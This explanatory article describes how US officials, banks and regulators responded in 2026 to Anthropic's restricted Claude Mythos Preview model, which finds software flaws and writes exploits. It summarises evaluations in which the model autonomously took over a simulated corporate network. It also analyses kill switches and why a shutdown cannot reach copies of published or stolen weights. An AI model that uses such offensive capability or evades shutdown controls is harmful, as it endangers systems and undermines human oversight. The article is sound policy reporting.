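# The Trump administration's response to Claude Mythos Preview

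## Claude Mythos Preview and United States AI policy before April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos" for short) is an artificial intelligence model that the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. It can find unknown security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. It is a different model from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

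The announcement came well into the Trump administration's second year of removing rules on AI. Officials warned the heads of large banks about the model. President Donald Trump answered an interviewer's question about a "kill switch" for AI. The White House drafted an executive order on government access to the most capable models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing, and he signed an altered version on June 2. Export controls on Anthropic's later models followed.

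### What Anthropic announced

Mythos is a general-purpose model in Anthropic's Claude family, and in April 2026 it was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, says that the company did not explicitly train Mythos to break into software and that the skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, other developers' models should gain the same skill as they get better at programming, and restraint by one company can only delay its spread.

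For several weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's staff used Mythos to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's developers don't know about and so haven't patched. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported finding thousands, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video component used in many other products. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. About a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen more findings.

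To attack a machine, someone must find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash the machine, steal from it or take control of it. Mythos improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. Mythos succeeded 181 times on the same exercise. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

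Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of them instead, which would let it prove later that it already had the evidence. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The figure of "thousands" therefore rests partly on the assumption that the unreviewed reports are as reliable as those 198.

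Anthropic distributed the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants were to use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own products and in open-source software, on which most commercial products depend. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The named partners included no government agency, although Anthropic said it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

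Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It expected models with similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted to give the defenders of the most important systems a head start. It also lacked safeguards good enough to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try out new ones on a less capable model first. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave a more specific reason for concern, which was that Mythos could turn a flaw into a finished exploit. In October 2026 Anthropic changed the restriction, moving the Glasswing members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

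### Tests outside Anthropic

The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, described two kinds of trial in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One was the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must get past a target system's defences to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

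Such puzzles test skills one by one, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps in the right order across many machines. So the institute had built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Evaluators gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack, and let it make ten attempts, with a large amount of computation allowed for each. Mythos was the first model to take over the network, which it did in three of the ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

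The simulation was easier than most real targets. The network had no active defenders, lacked security tools that companies often have, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos failed a different simulation, "Cooling Tower", which was built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers.

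Within weeks, the institute received a newer version of Mythos, which exceeded this limit. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the new version solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The same post reported that GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, matching the result that had set Mythos apart in April. This is relevant to every later proposal to manage the danger by restricting a single model.

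Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reached a mixed conclusion. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits, with a range of three to thirteen months. It was much less sure that Mythos was a similar advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also heavily funded the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When Mythos was used on curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that other AI tools had already scanned, the maintainers got one minor flaw and four false alarms.

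### Attack, defence and the time to patch

Repairing a program and breaking into it both begin with reading the code to find a mistake. Writing an exploit can help with repair, because it proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why users of Mythos reported few false alarms. According to Carlini and colleagues, the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A government that wants American software repaired has reason to spread such a model widely, but the risk of attacks is a reason to keep it scarce. Much of the argument in Washington was about who should get access, and in what order.

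The order matters because repair is slow. Someone has to report the flaw, the maintainer has to write a patch, the vendor has to ship it, and then every user has to install it. An intruder needs only one unpatched machine, and publishing the patch can help the intruder by revealing the flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* noted that the gap between finding a bug and building a working exploit had always slowed attackers down. Carlini and colleagues write that a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to get from a published flaw to an exploit. In one of their examples, Mythos did it in under a day for less than $2,000.

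Repairs lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the company had people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers. It advised everyone else to install updates faster, and automatically where possible.

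Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it breaks, which raised the same fears when they were new and are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is only partly apt, because a fuzzer finds the crash but leaves the exploit to a human. The researchers also acknowledge that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly, and the government was concerned with the short term in the spring of 2026.

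### Federal policy at that moment

The United States once had a rule aimed at almost exactly this kind of model. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" that pose serious security risks, such as automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. Companies developing these models had to give the government the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could find flaws and write exploits. Until the Commerce Department set more detailed criteria, this requirement generally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order did not require government approval before a model's release.

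Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, as he confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. It also told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered that aim.

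In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of fifty separate ones. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the department judged onerous. It also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, with named exceptions such as child safety and the states' own purchases of AI. The exceptions did not include the security of frontier models. Neither of Trump's orders replaced the reporting duty that had ended with Biden's or gave any official the power to hold a model back.

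Testing by agreement survived. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", yet he kept the testing and directed it at cyber, biological and chemical risks.

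CAISI remained active after its change of name. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the full extent of a model's abilities. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But participation was voluntary, as were any changes a developer made after a bad result.

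David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was the official most closely identified with the administration's approach. On March 26, less than two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, he said he was stepping down, Reuters reported. The job allowed him only 130 days of service, as Mitchell (2026) explained in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, and he became co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, an advisory role. Both of Trump's AI orders had given his former post a central part in carrying them out.

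Much of the response to Mythos came instead from offices that work mainly on security or finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. It is part of the Pentagon, which was in an open dispute with Anthropic that spring. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across agencies. The National Economic Council, in the White House, does similar work on economic policy.

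The Federal Reserve is the country's central bank and supervises its largest banks. The Treasury manages the government's finances and leads federal work on the security of the financial system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell raised the matter with the bank chiefs.

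## The warning to bank chiefs by Bessent and Powell

On Tuesday, April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the heads of the largest American banks were in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an advocacy group for big lenders. Bessent and Powell called them to the Treasury at short notice to discuss the model. The meeting became public two days later, and much of what is known about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

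### Who came and what they heard

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) listed five of the chief executives: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, although CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* cites sources who said he was invited. A CNBC report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, adds that the chiefs received the call around the time of a dinner and that Dimon was the only head of a major bank to miss the meeting. His absence probably mattered little, because JPMorgan was already a partner in Project Glasswing.

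Regulators class all the banks they summoned as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the wider financial system. According to unnamed sources in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, officials told the executives to take Mythos seriously and to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The officials raised no specific threat to any bank. The Treasury was giving this advice while the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court declined to suspend that designation the same week.

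Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News on April 10. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell hosted the bankers at the Treasury and explained the dangers to them. Reports of the guest list and the advice to test Mythos still rely on unnamed sources.

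Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out." In its announcement, Anthropic presented the restriction as a choice it had made for its own reasons, and mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with the government. One of the Reuters sources said the company had briefed senior officials before the launch. Briefing officials falls short of agreeing to wait for their approval, so Hassett may have overstated the government's role.

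A Treasury spokesperson gave a blander account the same day in a statement emailed to PYMNTS and reported in *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. The spokesperson said Bessent had convened the meeting to start a coordinated approach to rapid developments in AI and planned more meetings like it. The spokesperson also said a White House task force drawn from several agencies was carrying out the first phases of a plan to protect the country.

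The Federal Reserve at first declined to comment. On April 27, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, confirmed at a government roundtable on AI and cybersecurity that Bessent and Powell had convened the largest banks to discuss Mythos and its implications for cybersecurity. She called such discussions "extremely beneficial" to protecting the banking system. The Fed published her speech on May 1 as *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026).

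### How a software flaw could become a financial crisis

The fear in April was that a model like Mythos could help someone break into many banks at once, or into something they all depend on. Banks have dealt with hackers for decades, mostly as a routine business expense. When a thief breaks into one bank, that bank takes losses, and its customers and competitors carry on.

This is possible because banks run on the same few operating systems, use the same open-source components and rent computers from the same cloud companies. An intruder who knows of an unpatched flaw in one of those products has a way into every institution that uses it. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), published on May 7, describes the danger as one of "correlated failures", in which many firms go down together for the same reason. The danger is greater if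 a model can turn a flaw into an exploit in hours while banks need weeks to test and install a patch, because all of them are exposed over the same weeks.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer IMF note from the end of June, also focuses less on new types of attack than on shared infrastructure and attacks that move faster than people can respond.

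American banks send each other large sums through Fedwire, a payment system that the Federal Reserve operates. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly $4.6 trillion every working day. Private alternatives lack the capacity to handle all of this traffic.

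A bank normally counts on the payments it receives during the day to cover the ones it has to make. If an attack stops one large bank from paying, the banks expecting its money run short. They may then hold back their own payments to conserve cash, which leaves other banks short. A bank can own more than it owes and still be unable to make its payments that day. If Fedwire itself stopped, every bank that relies on it would have this problem.

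A cyberattack could also make depositors doubt their bank's records. A bank balance is an entry in a database, and customers keep money in the bank because they believe the entry is correct and that they can withdraw the money when they want. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* describes a worst case from the British government's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years. Customers who doubted their balances might try to withdraw their money, and no bank could repay everyone at once because banks lend or invest most deposits.

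Banks facing mass withdrawals have to raise cash, often by selling bonds and other assets quickly. Heavy selling pushes down prices, which reduces the value of the same assets at banks that no one has attacked. The IMF lists such fire sales among the possible results of a large incident, along with payment disruption and shortages of cash. Central banks' standard response to a run is to lend to sound banks until the panic passes. This works poorly if no one can tell which banks are sound because their records are missing or unreliable.

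It is much harder to say how likely any of this was in April. The officials at the Treasury meeting described no plot. None of the examples Anthropic had published concerned a bank specifically, although one browser attack would have let a malicious site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Banco de España (2026), the Spanish central bank, accepted that flaws in payment systems could interrupt transactions, but cautioned that the evidence then came only from Anthropic and that the announcement might be partly marketing. The British tests described above have since removed some of that doubt.

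The IMF also said the immediate risk was lower because few people had access to such a model and because specialised banking software, whose code is secret, is harder to attack than open-source software. It expected both protections to erode quickly. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed report* (2026), the Federal Reserve judged in its stability report on May 8 that the financial system was resilient overall, but noted rising concern about AI and cybersecurity. At the end of August, The Record reported that software companies were issuing noticeably more patches, but that no one had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

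### Why Powell's presence mattered

Some of the unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg took Powell's participation as a sign that the concern was systemic and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. There are good reasons for that interpretation. The Treasury could have passed on a warning about a risky product by itself. But if an attack spread from bank to bank, the government would need the powers of the Federal Reserve, which supervises the biggest banks, operates the payment system that connects them and lends to them in an emergency.

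The Fed also had no stake in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Its chair does not report to the president the way a cabinet secretary does, so Powell's attendance made it harder to dismiss the warning as politics. The guest list fits this reading too, because Bessent and Powell invited only banks whose failure could endanger others.

Powell left the post before taking the matter much further. At a Senate hearing on April 21, Senator Pete Ricketts asked Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, how the Fed should improve its planning for models like Mythos. Warsh answered that the technology was changing faster and faster and that a "forward-looking, reform-oriented central bank" had to be at the forefront of it, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). He also said that all the payment systems the Fed oversees needed substantial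 reform, as much to keep up with foreign competitors as to improve security.

### What banks and regulators did next

Insurance Journal's unnamed sources said that by April 10 Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos internally, and that other large institutions had access or expected it within days. Solomon backed up the report about Goldman on April 13, when he told stock analysts that the bank was "supplementing" its cyber defences, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026).

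Repairing the flaws was harder for the banks than running the model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told its clients on April 15 to expect a larger number of urgent patches. Its memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), advised them to keep a complete inventory of their devices and programs so that none would be missed when patching. It also advised them to check their suppliers' security and to divide their networks into segments, so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest. The firm admitted that none of these measures was new, and its advice was mostly to carry them out faster and more thoroughly.

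Bowman said in April that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. On May 14 Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury had been working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities, and would move on to the "super-regional" banks and then to community banks (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He expected a "smooth transition". Starting with the largest banks makes sense if the aim is to prevent a general crisis, but it meant that the banks with the smallest security staffs waited longest. Those banks depend on many of the same suppliers, and an attacker might well try them first.

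American supervisors added few new demands. On April 17, ten days after the meeting, three bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), revised their guidance on "model risk", which tells banks how to check the mathematical models they use in decisions such as lending. The new version no longer applies to generative AI, which produces text or code, or to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, so it does not cover Mythos, which is both.

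Bowman argued that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its purpose and that banks' other risk-management practices could cover the new tools. The change made it easier for a bank to use Mythos on its own defences, but it also left banks without specific federal guidance on how to check the model's work. The regulators seem to have recognised this gap. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) summarises the OCC's spring risk report, which listed cybersecurity threats and unsettled validation methods among the problems of advanced AI. The three agencies planned to ask the industry for information before going further.

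In July the same agencies addressed the security of the information their examiners collect, which includes details of banks' weaknesses that an attacker could exploit if it were stolen. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026), dated July 16, provides for examiners to read the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) added that the agencies would tell a bank about any significant breach of its confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented them.

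Other countries reacted almost as fast as the United States. Canada's Finance Ministry and central bank met bank executives on April 10, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that they had discussed Anthropic's model. British banks didn't have the model at first. On April 16, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said they would get access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

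On May 15, the Bank of England, the Treasury in London and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement on what firms should be doing, beginning with their boards. It called frontier models a "step-change in capability", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). According to the version published by the FCA, firms should be able to fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. They should also budget for the risk from old systems that vendors no longer support, and manage the risk from suppliers and open-source code. British banks could compare their own work with this published list, whereas the American bank chiefs were warned in a private conversation.

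Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also raised the matter with the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs and which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis. At his request, Anthropic agreed in May to brief the board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system, according to press reports cited in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). By the end of August, the argument behind the April meeting had become the board's official view. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), Bailey warned that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. The Record quotes him asking firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" and to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines.

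### Warren's criticism

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought the administration was weakening the defences it had told banks to strengthen. In a June 3 letter to Bessent, she wrote that he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access to the model, while leaving his deregulation programme in place (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

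As part of her case, she cited press reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30% and that CISA had lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025. On request, CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems and tells them privately what it finds. This service is most useful to banks that can't afford large security teams. With fewer staff, CISA would have less capacity to provide it just as the number of known flaws was rising.

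Warren's other main complaint was about the legal term "unsafe or unsound practice", which determines when examiners can order a bank to change its behaviour. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed narrowing it so that examiners would have to show that a practice was likely to do material harm to the bank's finances, not just that harm was "possible" or "plausible". If a bank left a serious flaw unrepaired and there was no sign that anyone had used it, an examiner might be sure that this was careless but unable to estimate the probability of an attack or the cost of the damage. Warren feared that examiners in that position would have to wait. She added that Bowman had made similar changes at the Federal Reserve without a vote of her colleagues.

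The proposed rule acknowledges that cybersecurity failings can count as unsafe. Mythos arguably makes the new test easier to meet, since a known flaw is more likely to cause harm once writing an exploit is quick and cheap. But examiners would still have to prove in each case that the test is met, and cybersecurity supervision is valuable largely because it allows them to act before an attack.

Warren's evidence on suppliers is relevant to the argument about systemic risk. She quoted a 2025 Federal Reserve research paper that found nearly all major financial institutions rely on the same cloud and security companies for many critical services. She noted that outside vendors were responsible for 30% of data breaches across all industries in 2025. Her recommendations included stronger rules on overseeing vendors and on finding and repairing flaws, as well as "bug bounties", in which an organisation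 pays outsiders who report flaws. The Pentagon had found more than 2,100 flaws that way since 2016.

Her letter argued that the administration had learned something alarming and had not changed course. The staff cuts and the proposed rule all came before April, so they were not a response to Mythos, and she did not show that any of them had led to a successful attack on a bank. She asked Bessent eight sets of questions, including how Mythos had affected the Treasury's guidance on the proposed rule and whether the department had analysed the cuts at CISA, and requested answers by June 16.

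No public reply from the Treasury has surfaced. The closest thing to one is Bessent's general case for lighter supervision, which he repeated at the end of August in remarks that Axios obtained in advance (*Bessent calls for less regulation to help small banks*, 2026). He said the rules written after the 2008 crisis contributed to the disappearance of half the country's small and community banks. He also said that "all that supervision did little" to prevent three of the largest bank failures in American history, which happened in 2023.

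This reply to Warren is only partly convincing. Silicon Valley Bank, the first of that year's large failures, collapsed after bond losses frightened its depositors, not because of a cyberattack. The episode supports the criticism that examiners can miss a serious problem or act on it too late, but it doesn't show that fewer examiners would catch more software flaws. Bowman's version is stronger. She wants supervisors to concentrate on risks that could cause a bank to fail, and by the reasoning of the April meeting, a major cyberattack would be one.

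### Bessent's part after April

On April 14, a week after warning the bank chiefs, Bessent praised Mythos at a *Wall Street Journal* event. He called it a "step function change in abilities" that would help keep the United States ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He put the American lead at three to six months. If that was right, the banks had very little time to make repairs before a foreign rival could have a similar model.

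In his May interview with CNBC, recorded during a summit in Beijing, Bessent still said the government's job was to find the "highest performance calculus", with the most innovation and the highest level of safety. American and Chinese officials were discussing at the time how to keep criminals and terrorists from using the most powerful models. Bessent called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "very good partners" and expected Google and OpenAI to make leaps similar to Anthropic's. He also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

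In late June Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy" and thought about AI every day. Mueller reported that week on how he came to have this role. People familiar with the talks told her that financial institutions had warned earlier in the year that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems, open to attack, and that Bessent had then sought a more active part in AI policy. Banks had worked for years with the Treasury and the Fed on other ways to move money during a severe outage, and Mythos added to the pressure.

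The account is plausible because it fits both the April guest list and Bessent's later interest in patching. But all its sources are unnamed, the Treasury did not comment, and Mueller does not date the warnings precisely enough to show whether they prompted the April meeting or followed it. She also credits Bessent with steering the administration away from a hands-off policy and helping to shape the June executive order, which put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws.

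AI dominated Bessent's appearance before the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, where members of both parties expressed concern about it, as *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reported. Bessent cited Mythos as a step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He also urged the United States to develop more open-source models, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). He said Chinese companies were "distilling" closed American models, which means training cheaper models on their outputs.

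That proposal is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the April meeting. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start because Anthropic could decide who used Mythos. Developers permanently give up that control when they publish a model for anyone to download, so an open model with the same capabilities would reach attackers and small banks on the same day. Bessent may have had less dangerous models in mind.

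Speculation then grew that Bessent would become the president's "AI czar", the job Sacks had left in March. Trump ended the speculation on September 25 by announcing on social media that Bessent would stay at the Treasury (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026).

A week later, on October 2, Axios asked Bessent about the growing calls for regulation, which by then included appeals from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to slow frontier development. Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI and said the country could not lose its lead to China, but conceded that "we have to be prepared for every occasion", according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). He said that if the companies thought development should slow down, they should slow down themselves.

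## Trump's "kill switch" answer and what it committed the government to

A week after the bank meeting, Trump discussed it in an interview with Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business, recorded on April 14 and broadcast the next day. Some listeners took one of his answers, "There should be," as support for an AI kill switch.

### The exchange

In Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026), a transcript from CQ Factbase, Bartiromo told Trump that Bessent and Powell had reportedly called an emergency meeting with the major banks over "the anthropic model". She said the worry was that criminals could hack into banks faster than the banks could respond, and asked whether he saw this as a systemic threat. "Not systemic, we'll work it out," Trump said. He talked about the investment AI was bringing into the country and the cures it would find, and added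 that "we have to be careful with it".

Trump then called Bessent "great" and Powell "a disaster", and said Powell was spending more than $3 billion on the Federal Reserve's buildings. Most of the next ten or so questions were about Powell, the criminal investigation into the building work and the Senate's vote on Warsh. Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources had seen Powell's part in the meeting as a sign that the danger was serious, but Trump treated it as a chance to complain about him.

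Bartiromo returned to AI and asked whether, in a worst case, the technology could undermine confidence in the banking system. "Yeah, probably," Trump said, though he thought it could also make banking better, safer and more secure. This is hard to reconcile with his first answer, in which he had just dismissed a systemic threat, because a general loss of confidence in banks is more or less what people mean by that term.

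Bartiromo ended her questions on AI by asking whether the government should "have some safeguards", then immediately asked, "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?" Trump replied, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and was building plants that nobody had imagined before. On the same day, Bessent put the American lead at three to six months. Bartiromo did not ask what the switch would be or who would control it, and her next question was about the midterm elections.

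### Assent to someone else's phrase

Bartiromo used the term "kill switch", and Trump did not repeat it. His words echo the form of her second question, so he was probably agreeing to a kill switch and not only to safeguards in general. But he was answering two questions in three words. He named no agency and proposed no rule. Neither of them named Mythos, and Bartiromo had asked only about "some" AI agents.

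News reports made the answer sound firmer. The Reuters story *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026) combined the two questions, presenting the kill switch as an example of a government safeguard. The story quoted Trump accurately, but "backs" in the headline suggests he had brought the position to the interview himself. The headline also limited the safeguards to banking, although Bartiromo's question about AI agents did not.

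The day after the broadcast, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes building highly superhuman AI, published *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). It quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, as calling Trump "exactly right" that advanced AI needs a robust off-switch so that humans never lose control of it. Trump had not mentioned losing control. Bartiromo had asked him about people using AI to rob or disrupt banks, a different problem against which a kill switch is less useful.

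The answer did not legally commit the government to anything. A president can direct agencies through an executive order, but not by agreeing with an interviewer. At that point, no federal AI policy gave an official the power to block a model's release or turn a model off.

### What each kind of switch can reach

*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) defines a kill switch as a mechanism for shutting down or disabling an AI system that malfunctions or acts dangerously. It might be an emergency stop that a person operates, or a control that cuts off the system's internet access. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) points out that no single button can shut down the strongest systems, because they run across many computers. The effect of a shutdown depends largely on who carries it out and where.

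The simplest case is a company that stops serving its own model. Customers of a hosted model never receive a copy of it. They send requests to computers that the company owns or rents, so the company can refuse one request, close one customer's account or withdraw the model from everyone. Businesses that use AI agents can have a similar control. MuleSoft, a software maker owned by Salesforce, sells "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that an agent needs to get into other systems.

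A provider's switch works only on computers that the provider controls. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run it. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, the developer can shut down its own service but not the other copies. A shutdown also doesn't undo the model's past work, so exploits already written with it still work.

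In April 2026 this kind of switch would have worked well on Mythos, since Anthropic decided who could use the model. But its users were mostly defenders, and turning it off would have interrupted banks' search for flaws just after Bessent and Powell had told them to start looking. The switch also would not have affected other companies' models, such as GPT-5.5.

Second, the government could order the company to shut its model down. The company would still have to carry out the order, so the shutdown would affect only computers the company could already reach. But the order would force the company to act even if it was slow, disagreed or would lose a lot of money. An official could also give the same order to several companies at once, though a developer in China would have no duty to obey. The government could probably make an American website stop offering a published model for download,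 but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from the argument that a country that restrains its own systems remains exposed to those built in the United States. American officials make the same argument about China.

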